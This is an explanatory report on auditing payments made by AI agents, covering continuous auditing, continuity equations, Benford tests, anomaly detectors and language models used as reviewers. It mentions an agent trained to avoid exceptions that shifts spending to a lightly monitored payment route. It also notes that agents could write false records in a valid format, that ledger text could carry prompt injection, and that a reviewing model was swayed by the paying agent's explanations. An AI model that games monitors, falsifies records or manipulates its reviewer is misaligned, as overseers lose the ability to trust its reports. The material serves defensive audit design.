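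After an audit, public bodies held fewer auctions and awarded more contracts directly to a supplier of their choice. They cited emergencies to justify more than half of the shift. Fewer suppliers competed, and some evidence suggested that prices rose. The government had been promoting auctions, so the audits worked against its policy.

The cause seems to have been the auditors' checklist, which had 53 checks for auctions and only 4 to 7 for direct contracts. If an honest official gets 1% of steps wrong, and the mistakes are independent, running every check would find a mistake in 41% of auctions but in only 4 to 7% of direct contracts. In practice, auditors ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on direct contracts and found twice as many infractions. Formal sanctions were rare, but 73% of the officials who answered a survey thought the overall consequences of an infraction were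 at least as bad as losing 5% of a year's income.

An agent could shift in the same direction without fear. Suppose a firm checks card purchases against orders and delivery counts but barely checks x402 payments, and its developers train the agent to avoid exceptions. Training will then teach the agent to favour sellers who accept x402, even if they charge more or deliver less.

Gerardino and colleagues suggest several remedies that would suit agents too. Auditors can check a similar number of steps under each procedure, examine the reasons given for using the simpler one, and audit its heaviest users more often. A firm that starts monitoring one payment route should also compare its spending per completed task across all routes, before and after. If spending falls on the monitored route but rises by as much on another, the monitor hasn't saved any money.

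## Continuous auditing in working companies

A firm can compare its spending across payment routes only if it collects data on all of them. Continuous auditing systems collect this data automatically, usually once a day.

### The audit cycle

Suppose the firm that bought the monitors runs such a system overnight. The cycle has seven steps:

1. The system copies the day's orders, delivery records, invoices and payments. It can read the firm's records but not change them.
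2. It tests each record against fixed rules, such as "no two invoices from one supplier share a number" or "nobody approves their own order".
3. It compares totals with a model of what they should be. If the warehouse received $50,000 of goods last week, the payments for them should come to about $50,000.
4. It raises an exception for each record or total that fails.
5. It ranks the exceptions so that reviewers start with the most important.
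6. An auditor examines the evidence and records whether each exception was fraud, a mistake or a legitimate payment.
7. The auditors use these verdicts to revise the tests. If a rule has produced 200 exceptions and all were legitimate, they may narrow it.

Fixed rules and expected totals catch different problems. Entering an invoice twice breaks a rule even if that week's total payments look normal. A supplier who adds 8% to every invoice may break no rule, but the firm's total payments will be higher than expected for the deliveries it received.

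*Continuous IT System Auditing* (Walker, 2015) distinguishes continuous auditing, which auditors own, from continuous monitoring, which managers and IT staff own. Both can use the same software, but if managers own it, a manager who overrides the payment controls may also be able to switch off the tests.

### The Bell Laboratories system

AT&T Bell Laboratories built an early continuous auditing system, the Continuous Process Audit System (CPAS), for AT&T's internal auditors. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018, a reprint of their 1991 paper) presents CPAS as a way to audit large systems that no longer produced paper documents.

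*The CPAS / CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) describes an auditing system at AT&T, whose mainframes already produced regular reports for managers. The team's only change to the mainframes was to add an instruction to send copies of certain reports to the auditors' own workstation. Software on the workstation extracted figures such as the number of bills due, the number held back because of serious errors, and the total billed, then checked that they were consistent. For example, the dollars billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus those that failed data checks, adjusted for any change in the value of invoices held back.

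The team tried the prototype on two very large financial systems. Based on that experience, Vasarhelyi recommends four levels of alarm. The first concerns faults in the audit system itself. The second goes to operating managers, the third goes to an auditor, and the fourth warns senior management of a crisis.

The team found it hard to decide what the system should test because knowledge of how billing worked was scattered across manuals, charts, managers and auditors. Vasarhelyi admits that there was "very little validation" of the rules the team built in, so a new system may check every transaction daily against untested rules. Most organisations also lacked the data to set sensible alarm thresholds and would have to run the system for a while to collect it.

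Vasarhelyi also worried that replacing a clerk who records sales with a device removes the clerk's supervisor too. The company then loses the "sniff test", the supervisor's ability to notice something odd that no programmer anticipated. The ACFE's figures on tips suggest that this is a serious loss.

### Continuity equations

Goods and money pass through a company in stages, and the quantity that leaves one stage should predict the quantity that reaches the next. A continuity equation expresses that relationship as a formula.

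Vasarhelyi gives an invented example from long-distance billing. A telephone company receives tapes of call records from other companies and turns every 2.3 tapes, on average, into one dataset. A dataset holds 130,000 calls at an average of 71 cents each, and a 25% discount applies to 47% of the calls. Each tape should therefore lead to bills of

130,000 / 2.3 × $0.71 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.47) ≈ $35,400

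If a hundred tapes arrive and the company bills only $2 million, it has probably lost some call records between receiving the tapes and printing the bills.

The accuracy of the prediction depends on how stable the ratios are. If the number of tapes per dataset normally varies between 1.8 and 2.8, expected billing ranges from about $29,100 to $45,300 per tape, so the company could lose 18% of its revenue without triggering an alarm. Vasarhelyi's remedy is to use separate ratios for different sources. In the example, small independent companies send 0.7 tapes per dataset and the large Bell companies send 2.7. A single average for both might trigger an alarm whenever the mix of companies changed, even though nothing was wrong.

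Kogan, Alles and colleagues (2014), in *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Data Level Auditing System*, applied continuity equations to a hospital supply chain, where goods arrive some days after the order and payment follows some days after the goods. In their simplest form, the equations are

receipts on day t = a × orders on day t − m

payments on day t = b × receipts on day t − n

Here, a is the share of ordered goods that arrives, b is the price per unit, and m and n are the delays in days. The auditors estimate all four from past records. Real orders often arrive in several deliveries, so a working model has to use data from many earlier days.

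Suppose a hospital orders 1,000 boxes of gloves every day at $10 a box. In the past, 98% of the boxes have arrived after four days, and the hospital has paid for them ten days later. The equations predict that 980 boxes will arrive and that the hospital will pay $9,800 for them. If predictions are typically wrong by about 2%, the auditors might set the alarm at three times that, or 6%. A payment then passes if it is between $9,212 and $10,388.

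Suppose a hospital orders 1,000 boxes at $10 each and receives 980. If the supplier bills for 1,080 boxes, the $10,800 payment raises an exception. If it bills for 1,000, the $10,000 payment passes, although the hospital has paid for 20 boxes that never came. Three-way matching would detect the shortfall, but a continuity equation uses only totals, so it also works for agent purchases that lack an order number.

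Kogan and colleagues planted errors in the hospital data to test their models. The models detected more of them when auditors corrected each error as soon as they found it, because an error left in the records distorts later predictions. In the glove example, if a clerk types 1,980 boxes instead of 980, the payment equation predicts a payment of $19,800 ten days later. A fraudulent bill for that amount would pass, and the correct payment of $9,800 would raise an exception. An auditor who reviews the accounts once a year can't prevent this, so part of the benefit of continuous auditing depends on people acting on exceptions promptly.

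Planted errors are easier to catch than theft by someone who knows the alarm threshold. A supplier who overcharges the hospital by $200 a day would rarely cause an alarm on any single day, but the auditors could add up the differences between predicted and actual payments. After 25 daily payments, the overcharge comes to $5,000. If daily prediction errors of about $196 are independent, they partly cancel out and typically add up to about $980. A threshold of three times that, about $2,940, would expose the supplier. However, if the auditors re-estimate the price from recent payments, the overcharge will gradually become part of the predictions. They should compare b with the contract price instead.

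Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2021) later added a further layer of tests. In *Design and evaluation of an advanced continuous data level auditing system*, they tried the three-layer design on a construction company's journal entries and reported that it made audits more effective and efficient. Both studies used past data, so they show what a system could have flagged more than how a busy audit department would have responded.

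### How much of an audit Siemens could automate

Internal auditors at Siemens, the engineering company, were short of staff time. Walker reports that a single audit of the company's SAP accounting software took almost 70 person-days, so the team could visit each site only once every two years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, required more frequent audits.

*Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2018; first published in 2006) describes a pilot in a company's US internal IT audit department. The system monitored the controls themselves. It was separate from the accounting software and could only read from it. Such a system might check each night whether the software still prevents a user who creates vendors from paying them. This test can find a missing safeguard before anyone exploits it, but it can't detect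 a theft by two employees who each stay within their permissions.

Walker reports two measures of how much of the audit the team could automate. According to a 2012 paper by Vasarhelyi and colleagues, the auditors first estimated that they could automate 25% of their audit actions and later found the figure was 68%. The pilot study instead counted controls and found that half could move to the new system with little or no change, and roughly another quarter could after some redesign.

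Overall, software could do about two thirds of the work, far more than the auditors expected. Alles and colleagues likewise conclude that people grossly underestimate how much of an audit they can reduce to explicit rules. They also found that the team had to redesign some procedures, because a typical procedure mixed steps a program could perform with steps that needed judgement.

These are shares of audit work, so they don't measure what share of errors or frauds the system would catch. They also come from one department that audited standardised software. Walker's estimate that Siemens would save $53 million in the first year is weaker still. It relies on the audit team's own case for funding the project and assumes that automating 68% of the actions removes 68% of the labour, although someone still has to review the exceptions.

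Siemens later started a much larger project. Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008) describes a plan to monitor purchasing across 1,300 business units in 190 countries, using data from 800 SAP systems and 500 other systems. The company was then recovering from a corruption scandal. John Verver of ACL, an audit software company, said continuous monitoring might have prevented it. Verver had a commercial interest in that claim, and warnings help only if the executives who receive them are willing to act.

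### Too many exceptions

Alles and colleagues report that one of the most serious problems in the Siemens pilot was alarm floods, in which a system raises more exceptions than auditors can review.

The Siemens team's solution was to arrange alarms in a hierarchy and send each type to the person whose job it concerned. If a faulty setting in one system causes 400 payments to fail, an auditor needs one alarm about the setting, not 400 about the payments. A clerk can deal with a missing invoice number, but an auditor should look into an employee who has approved their own order. This shortens the queues without discarding anything, but it doesn't help an auditor choose between 50 exceptions of the same type.

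For that, auditors need a score. *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous Auditing catalyst* mentions two proposals. Perols and Murthy (2012) suggested information fusion, which means combining the results of several tests into one judgement. Li, Chan and Kogan (2016) suggested belief functions, which give each failed test a weight between 0 and 1 as evidence that something is wrong. In the simplest version, two failed tests with weights u and v combine to give

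score = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − v)

Suppose one test flags payments to new bank accounts, with a weight of 0.5, and another flags round amounts, with a weight of 0.3. A payment that fails both scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, so it ranks above a payment that fails only one. The remaining 0.35 means "unknown". If the score were an ordinary probability, the 0.35 would be the chance that the payment is proper, though the tests have produced no evidence of that.

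The formula assumes that the tests provide independent evidence. If new suppliers tend to send round-number invoices whether or not they are honest, the second failed test adds little evidence, and the score is too high. The score also isn't the probability that the payment is improper, because that probability depends on how rare improper payments are. The score can still rank exceptions in a useful order.

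Auditors who rank exceptions by suspicion alone can waste time on small sums. An exception with a score of 0.65 that concerns $20 would rank above one with a score of 0.3 that concerns $5,000. Multiplying each score by the amount that a review could recover gives 13 and 1,500, which reverses the order.

A firm can test a ranking method by reviewing every exception for a month in random order, then checking how many of the improper payments the method would have placed in the first 100. The firm needs to repeat this occasionally, because auditors who review only the top of the list never learn when a low-weight test was right, and its weight stays low.

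### How widely companies use it

Companies have adopted continuous auditing more slowly than early surveys suggested. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, 2018) cites a 2006 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which half of the responding firms used some form of continuous auditing and most of the others planned to start soon. In the ACFE's 2026 study, 49% of the victim firms had proactive data monitoring. The two samples are very different, and firms with good monitoring may be less likely to become victims, but the figures give no sign that most of the firms planning to start did so.

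Cost is one likely reason. Vasarhelyi expected a continuous audit to cost more to set up than a traditional one, because somebody has to describe the company's systems in detail and keep that description current. Many firms settle for something simpler. Walker notes that auditors tend to start with tools likely to bring quick success, such as those already built into their software.

The best recent account of auditing agents in a working financial business concerns identity checks, not payments. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that verified applicants for a consumer credit product. About four in five cases took less than a day, compared with several days for manual processing. Internal audit, rather than simulated attacks, uncovered the most serious failures.

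In one case, the agents relied on a policy that the company had replaced, so they demanded extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. Every decision would have passed a test that compared it with the policy the agents had retrieved. A comparison with earlier weeks might also have shown nothing unusual, because the agents may have continued as before while the policy changed. To catch this fault, a test has to compare decisions with the current policy, obtained from the department that issues it.

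Regulators have set few specific standards for this work. Guda and colleagues point out that in April 2026 US bank supervisors revised their guidance on managing models and left generative and agentic AI out of its scope.

### Fuller logs that don't connect

An agent can leave a much more detailed record of its work than a human buyer does. It can log every instruction it received, every page it read and every program it called, so an investigator can see what was on the seller's page when the agent chose that seller.

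A detailed log is of little use if auditors can't tell which payment each entry belongs to. At the company Guda and colleagues describe, the logs recorded all the agents' calls to other programs, but auditors couldn't trace those calls to the customers' cases. The work passed through several agents, including one that retrieved documents, one that reasoned about them, and one that combined the results. The messages between agents turned out to be the most useful place to record evidence. For payments, each message would need to carry the order number or task reference from the start.

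Guda and colleagues also propose a formal check that uses a case number to collect every linked record, then decides whether the records meet five requirements. They prove that the check gives the right answer, but the proof covers only what the records contain, so the check will accept a false statement if an agent has written it in the right format with the right case number.

### Which tests need outside records

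AT&T's auditors took their figures from the billing system's own reports, reasonably assuming that the reports hadn't been falsified. Auditors can't assume that with a paying agent, because the agent that wrote the record may also have made the error or broken the rules. An agent's log can reveal a fault, such as two payments for one invoice, but a log that shows no faults doesn't prove there were none. The table lists records that the agent didn't write.

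| Question | The agent's own record | Independent record |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the agent pay, and to whom? | Payment log | Bank or card statement, or the blockchain ledger |
| What had the principal authorised? | Summary of its instructions | Signed mandate from the principal's own files |
| Did the goods arrive? | Order confirmation | Warehouse count |
| Did the data or computing time arrive? | Saved results | Log from a gateway that the agent can't edit |
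| Is the supplier real? | Notes from its search | Company register, or the bank's check of the account name |
| Who changed the agent's limits? | Current settings | Card provider's record of changes |

When auditors reconcile the agent's log with the bank statement, they should check each payment on the statement against the log, as well as each log entry against the statement. A thief would try to keep payments out of the log, and checks that start from the log can't find payments missing from it.

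Even outside records can prove less than they appear to. A carrier's delivery confirmation shows that a box arrived, but not that it contained 40 monitors. When a service is billed by use, the meter reading is independent of the agent, but it still comes from the seller. The buyer therefore has to supply some of the evidence, which for physical goods usually means having a person count them.

### When agents pay in seconds

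A nightly audit suits a department that pays invoices after 30 days, but it can be too slow for an agent that pays immediately. An agent that makes a faulty $5 purchase every ten seconds will spend $1,800 in an hour and $43,200 in a day, most of it before the overnight tests run.

Vasarhelyi distinguished between measuring a process from its daily reports and monitoring it so that someone can interrupt it. Tests that need only the payment, the mandate and earlier payments can run before the money leaves, even within the two seconds that Stripe allows for approving a card purchase. These tests include spending limits, duplicate checks and structuring checks, which add up recent payments to the same supplier.

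Continuity equations and delivery checks can't run until there is evidence to check, so the firm has to limit what it could lose in the meantime. If a delivery count takes three days to arrive and the agent can spend $1,000 a day, it could spend $3,000 before the first missing delivery raises an exception. If that is too much, the firm can lower the daily limit or require a delivery count before the agent orders again from the same supplier.

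### When an update changes what is normal

An agent's purchasing patterns can change overnight if someone edits its instructions or its provider updates the model, whereas a purchasing department's patterns change gradually, as staff leave and suppliers raise their prices.

Suppose an agent spends an average of $4.00 on data per completed task, and the daily average typically varies by 50 cents. After a change to its instructions, it checks two sources instead of one, and its average rises to $6.00. The $2.00 increase is four times the usual variation, so every day now produces an exception, although the agent may be doing better work.

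Calculating a new average from only the days since the update has two drawbacks. The new average is uncertain at first. It could easily be wrong by 25 cents after four days, and by 10 cents after 25 days. More seriously, if the update also made the agent pay for data it didn't need, the new average includes that waste and the system stops flagging it.

A firm can avoid some of this by running the new version on last month's tasks, with payments disabled, before using it. The auditors can then see which purchases would change and ask whether each change makes sense. The firm should also record the model and the version of the instructions with every payment, so that the tests can use a separate average for each version, just as Vasarhelyi's telephone company needed separate ratios for different senders of tapes.

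The version label may be wrong if a provider changes a model without renaming it. To detect that, the firm can give the agent the same small set of practice tasks every day and look for sudden changes in its choices. Some tests don't need an average and apply to any model. For example, a payment shouldn't exceed its mandate, and the firm shouldn't pay for 40 monitors if the warehouse counted 38.

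## Tests of anomaly detection on ledgers and financial records

Anomaly detection can flag faults that no fixed test covers. Researchers have tried it mostly on journal entries, the records in a company's ledger that show the accounts, amount and date of each transaction and who entered it.

Each of the three main families of method depends on an assumption. Digit tests rely on honest amounts following a known pattern. Unsupervised detectors, which learn from unlabelled records, rely on improper records being rare and different from proper ones. Supervised models, which learn from records labelled as fraudulent or honest, rely on future frauds resembling the ones investigators have caught.

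### Benford's law

In many collections of numbers, small first digits are much more common than large ones. Under Benford's law, the share of numbers with first digit d is

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, the first digit is 1 in 30.1% of amounts, 2 in 17.6% and 9 in only 4.6%. Amounts that grow steadily fit this pattern because they spend longer on the low digits. A bill of $100 has to double before its first digit changes to 2, but a bill of $900 has to grow by only 11% to reach $1,000. Amounts that combine many prices and quantities also tend to follow the law.

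Forensic accountants often test the first two digits of each amount together, because thieves who stay under a limit tend to produce amounts just below it. For a two-digit number n from 10 to 99, the expected share of amounts starting with n is log10(1 + 1/n).

Suppose an agent may pay up to $5,000 without approval. Of its 1,000 payments, 40 begin with 49. The expected share is log10(1 + 1/49), or 0.877%, so about 9 payments should begin that way. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.00877 × 0.99123), or about 2.95, which gives a z-score of

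z = (40 − 8.77) / 2.95 ≈ 10.6

If the data follow Benford's law, about one of the 90 digit pairs will have a z-score above 2.6 or below -2.6 by chance. Chance can't plausibly explain a z-score of 10.6.

The excess could still have an innocent explanation. The test treats $49, $490 and $4,900 alike, so the auditor next lists the 40 payments. If most are between $4,900 and $4,999, the agent may be structuring. If they are all $49 for the same software subscription, nothing is wrong.

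### Why agents' purchases break the law

Fixed prices and narrow price ranges are common in what agents buy, and both can fail a Benford test without any fraud. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases of computing time, half costing between $20 and $29.99 and half between $30 and $39.99. Auditors usually compare all nine first digits at once with the chi-square statistic:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

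At the 1% significance level, the threshold is about 20. The agent's honest purchases score 242, because none of the amounts begins with a 1 and half begin with a 3.

Cerioli, Barabesi and colleagues (2018), in *Newcomb–Benford law and the detection of frauds in international trade*, used simulated traders to measure how often a first-digit test flags honest ones. They drew prices and quantities at random from a year of Italian customs declarations and set the test to flag 1% of traders whose amounts follow the Newcomb–Benford law. The table shows the share of honest traders it actually flagged.

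| Transactions per trader | One product | Five products | 20 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 7.1% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 500 | 13.2% | 12.6% | 6.2% |

For specialised traders, the false-positive rate rises with sample size, because their digits really do differ from Benford's law and a larger sample makes that innocent difference easier to detect. An agent that buys one database query at a time would probably have a higher false-positive rate, because its payments vary even less than those of these traders, who bought varying quantities. For the two-digit test, Cerioli and colleagues suggest having at least one product for every five transactions.

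Where the law holds, the test is best at detecting the pattern that structuring leaves. In simulations with 50 transactions, a trader who invented a fifth of the values and spread them evenly over all digit pairs failed the test only 3% of the time. When the invented values all began with the same two digits, as they might if the trader were avoiding a duty threshold, the failure rate was 71%.

Cerioli and colleagues also developed a test for specialised traders that compares each one with simulated honest traders in the same goods. In one simulation, every trader dealt in a single product, and 5% of them cheated on half of their 500 transactions. The ordinary test caught all the cheats, but only 28% of the traders it flagged were cheating. The adjusted test caught 89% of the cheats, and 81% of those it flagged were cheating. A firm could test an agent in a similar way, using its suppliers'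 price lists to simulate honest purchases.

A digit test can only start an inquiry. Some of the irregularities it finds don't indicate fraud (Journal of Accountancy, 2022). The test also relies on people being bad at inventing realistic digits, but software can generate them easily. For example, raising 10 to a random power between 0 and 4 produces amounts that follow Benford's law.

### Isolation forests and autoencoders

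Unsupervised detectors can use every field in an entry, including the account, the user and the date. *Detection of Accounting Anomalies in the Latent Space* (Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes global anomalies, which contain a rare value, from local anomalies, which combine common values in a rare way. A $90,000 hotel bill would be a global anomaly, while an ordinary hotel bill would be a local one if it were entered by a warehouse clerk who normally enters only deliveries.

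An isolation forest splits the data at random until each entry is alone. Suppose seven payments are between $90 and $110 and an eighth is $500. A random cut between $90 and $500 has a 95% chance of landing above $110, which isolates the $500 payment in one cut. A payment in the middle of the group needs at least two cuts. If entries have several fields, each cut uses one chosen at random.

The forest repeats this with hundreds of random trees and averages the number of cuts, h, that each entry needs. The score is

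score = 2^(−h/c)

where c is the number of cuts expected for an ordinary entry, about 10.2 when each tree uses 256 entries. An entry that needs four cuts scores 0.76, and one that needs twelve scores 0.44. Local anomalies are harder to isolate because no single cut separates them from the rest.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each ledger entry into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Because those numbers can't hold every detail, the network has to learn regularities. If a supplier's invoices always go to the computing account, the network can rebuild the account from the supplier and needn't store both. When one of that supplier's invoices goes to the travel account, the network tends to rebuild it as computing. The difference between the original and the rebuilt entry is the anomaly score.

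*Detection of Anomalies in Large Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks* (Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to apply deep autoencoders to journal entries, using two real datasets. Auditors and forensic accountants who reviewed the flagged entries considered them worth following up. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knew how many improper entries the network had missed.

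### Tests with planted anomalies

Researchers usually measure detection by planting anomalies themselves. Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, generated 51,076 entries for an invented garden-tool company and altered 573 of them (1.1%). They compared an isolation forest and an autoencoder with four standard audit rules, which flag the largest amounts, large cash payments, late entries, and entries made at night or on weekends.

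| Method | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four audit rules | 100% | 19.8% | 5% |
| Isolation forest | 97% | 11.0% | 9% |
| Autoencoder | 24% | 0.7% | 27% |
| Flagged by both the rules and the forest | 97% | 2.4% | 31% |
| Forest that also receives the rules' results | 100% | 3.7% | 23% |

The rules' perfect detection rate is uninformative because the researchers planted anomalies only among entries the rules already flagged. For the same reason, requiring a flag from both the rules and the forest did not lower the forest's detection rate. In a real ledger, that requirement would miss every fraud that breaks no rule. The false-positive rates are more informative, though they come from simulated bookkeeping. If one entry in 10,000 were anomalous, an isolation forest with the same error rates would have a precision below 0.1%.

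In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) used real ledgers from four companies, with between 3,461 and 279,975 postings (single lines of an entry). They altered 1.5% of the postings in five ways, such as inserting an extreme amount or an account that appeared nowhere else. They looked at the 100 postings that each of nine detectors ranked most suspicious, since an auditor has time to review only a few.

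On the largest ledger, 98 of the autoencoder's top 100 were planted anomalies. But at least 95 of those were of one kind, postings to an account that appeared nowhere else, which a one-line rule would also find. A simpler detector, which scores each posting by how far it is from its fifth most similar posting, found 34 anomalies in its top 100 but covered more kinds. The isolation forest found 11, and on the three smaller ledgers only 3 or 4, when random selection would find 1.5. These low counts are consistent with its 97% detection rate on the garden-tool ledger, where it flagged 6,100 entries, because a detector can rank most anomalies in the top 12% of a ledger and still put few of them in the top 100.

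The autoencoder's success with new accounts also depended on how the researchers had coded the data. Each account had its own column, so an account used only once stood out. For the account on the other side of the posting, only the 20 most common values had their own columns, and the rest shared a measure of frequency. No detector found more than 15% of the new accounts on that side. A firm could miss payments to invented suppliers in the same way if its software groups rare suppliers together.

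### Rare but legitimate

Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev also tested the detectors on a public synthetic ledger with 102,429 entries, of which 850 (0.83%) were anomalous. For five of the nine detectors, at least 96 of the 100 entries ranked most anomalous were legitimate entries on rarely used accounts, such as wages, rent and utilities. A company pays rent only 12 times a year, so its rent payments are rare, but that does not make them suspicious.

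The distance-based detector did better. Its top 1,000 entries contained 215 anomalies (a precision of 21.5%), for a detection rate of 25% and a false-positive rate of 0.8%. Like the other detectors, it found almost none of the "cross-linked clearings", payments that claim to settle an unrelated transaction. Each of these payments looks normal by itself, and the detectors examined entries one at a time.

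A comparison of each payment with the entry it was recorded as settling ranked all 20 of these anomalies in the top 1,000. It only counted differences in the user, description and amount. The researchers devised it after seeing what the detectors had missed, so the result somewhat overstates the method's performance, but it uses the same principle as three-way matching.

Reviewers' verdicts can help a detector find more anomalies, but mostly of the kinds it already finds. In another test on the public ledger, a simulated auditor reviewed 100 entries in batches of 25, and the detector retrained on the verdicts after each batch. On average, the number of anomalies found rose from 40 to 68, while the number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight. The auditor could confirm only the kinds that ranked high enough on the detector's list to be reviewed.

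### Models trained on known frauds

Labels greatly improve detection when there are enough of them. On the public ledger, 83 of the 100 entries ranked highest by a supervised model were anomalies, compared with 40 for the best unsupervised detector. The supervised model still missed the cross-linked clearings. Few companies have hundreds of confirmed frauds to train a model on.

The largest collections of real labelled frauds come from regulators. Bao, Ke and colleagues used SEC enforcement actions to build a model that predicts which listed US companies are misstating their accounts. They summarise the model in *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020). The model uses 28 figures from each company's published accounts, such as inventories and total assets.

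Frauds are so rare that a model could be right over 99% of the time by labeling every company honest. Bao and colleagues therefore used RUSBoost, which combines the votes of a series of simple models. Each model is trained on the known frauds and a random selection of the other companies, with more weight on cases that earlier models got wrong.

The model was trained on earlier years and tested on 2003 to 2008. Its AUC was 72.5%, meaning it gives a randomly chosen fraudulent company a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one 72.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. An older type of model, a logistic regression on 14 financial ratios, scored 67.2%.

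A model with an AUC of 72.5% can still have very low precision. Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, reran the published code and reports that only 964 of the 146,045 company-years (0.7%) involved a known fraud. When the model flagged the top 1% of companies each year, 16 of the roughly 355 flagged were known frauds, a precision of 4.5% with a false-positive rate of about 1%.

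Walker, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, also argued that the 16 hits were inflated. Many frauds last several years. If a company's early fraudulent years are in the training data and its later ones are in the test, a flexible model can learn to recognise the company instead of the fraud. Bao and colleagues knew this and relabelled the early years of such frauds as honest. However, they had split 17 of the 413 cases in two at a missing year of data, so the relabelling treated each half as a separate fraud.

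The car-parts maker Delphi was one of these cases. Its early years stayed in the training data as fraud, and the model then flagged the same fraud in 2003 and 2004. Ten of the 16 hits came from the 17 split cases. When Walker rejoined the split cases, the hits fell to 9 and the precision to 2.5%, just below the 2.63% reported for an older logistic regression.

Bao and colleagues published a reply. Walker's correction seems right on the main point, because a fraud with a gap in its data is still one fraud. But his conclusion that the older model is better is too strong. The difference between 2.5% and 2.63% is less than one company out of 355, so the corrected results give no good reason to prefer either model.

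A firm that trains a monitor on its own past cases could make the same mistake. If a dishonest supplier's invoices appear in both the training and test data, the monitor may have learned only to recognize that supplier's name. The firm should keep all of each supplier's payments in just one of the two sets.

The labels also include only frauds that the SEC pursued. If Dyck and colleagues are right that about two thirds of corporate fraud stays hidden, some companies labelled honest had committed fraud. In that case, the model was trained on some mislabelled examples, and some of its apparent false alarms may have been real frauds.

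### F1

Studies of language models as reviewers usually report F1, which combines precision and the detection rate in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 is high only if the detection rate and precision are both high. The example monitor, with a detection rate of 80% and precision of 14%, has an F1 of 24%.

F1 also depends on the base rate, so scores from tests with different base rates can't be compared directly. If half of all payments were improper, the same monitor, still with a 5% false-positive rate, would have a precision of 94% and an F1 of 86%.

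### Language models as reviewers of ledgers

*AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) gave journal entries to language models and asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The models had not been trained on labelled entries. The first test used 5,000 entries, 50 of them (1%) anomalous, from the garden-tool ledger, which first circulated in 2024. The table shows some of the results, with precision and F1 calculated for the anomalous entries.

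| Reviewer | Anomalies found, out of 50 | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rules | 50 | 19.0% | 5% | 10% |
| Isolation forest | 50 | 3.4% | 23% | 37% |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 0.2% | 80% | 87% |
| Gemma 7B | 50 | 1.4% | 42% | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 9.4% | 10% | 18% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 49 | 14.4% | 6% | 12% |

These figures are lower than the published ones, which average the results for anomalous and normal entries. Almost any reviewer has close to 100% precision on normal entries, so averaging raises Mistral 8B's precision to 90% and the audit rules' to 53%.

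Mistral 8B did well, with 12 false alarms, but a larger model from the same company had 711. A firm couldn't have known which would do better without testing both on labelled data. All of these models are now well behind the best available.

The second test used 5,000 transactions from a real company, none of them confirmed frauds. Audit rules approved by the client labeled 329 of the transactions as anomalous. Gemma 7B found 78% of these, with a false-positive rate of 0.7%. These figures measure how well the model agreed with the rules, and its instructions already contained bookkeeping guidelines.

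The model also received the isolation forest's result for each transaction. Without it, Gemma 7B's false alarms rose from 32 to 1,973. The published totals for the two runs differ by a few hundred transactions, which can't explain the increase. Most of the model's precision seems to have come from using the forest as a first screen. Kadir and colleagues also warn of prompt injection through an entry's free-text description, which an AI agent with payment authority might write itself.

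### Simulated market manipulation

Newer models have done better than chance, but worse than a simple statistical model, at detecting manipulation in simulated financial markets. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on 900 trading records. The records included wash trading, in which a trader buys and sells to create false activity, and spoofing, in which a trader places large orders and cancels them. Each model saw a marked record with up to four records on either side and had to decide whether the marked one was part of a manipulation, as half of the marked records were.

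| Reviewer | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 71% | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77% | 62% | 62% |
| Claude Fable | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 60% | 71% |
| Hand-written rules | 72% | 80% | 70% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The scores are averages over 45 groups of records, so F1 can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns. Logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. It used 17 measurements from the same records the language models saw. Its F1 was 18.4 to 28.6 percentage points higher than each language model's on the records where that model gave a valid answer.

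The comparison favours logistic regression, which learned from 900 labelled examples made by the same generator, while the language models had none. The regression could therefore learn patterns specific to that generator. It scored 100% on "marking the close", which means trading near the end of a period to move the final price, even though the records didn't show where the period ended. The language models scored between 53% and 71%. Part of the gap therefore comes from the regression's access to labelled examples, rather than from the language models being worse at reading records. However, giving the language models the same 17 measurements didn't consistently help them.

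The hand-written rules are a fairer comparison because they needed no labelled examples. They performed about as well as the best language models, but the people who wrote the rules knew how the generator worked.

Half the records were improper, so Claude Fable's precision and detection rate of 75% mean that it flagged about a quarter of the proper records. Even logistic regression flagged about a tenth of them, so none of these reviewers could screen ordinary payments on its own.

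The language models also relied on the traders' names. In another version of the test, these names hinted at the traders' roles, and replacing them with neutral labels lowered F1 by 8 to 18 points, although the trades were the same. Suppliers choose their own names, so a firm should test its reviewing model with the names removed.

Luo and colleagues also asked the models to check 128 trading orders that broke a rule or exceeded the trader's resources. Claude Fable wrongly accepted 8 of them when it saw only the rules, the account and the order. When it also saw the trading agent's explanation, it accepted 19. Instructions to check each requirement reduced the number to 2. Claude Fable never rejected a valid order in any of these conditions. The other three models showed no clear effect. Withholding the paying agent's explanation or requiring an explicit check therefore helps with at least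 one model.

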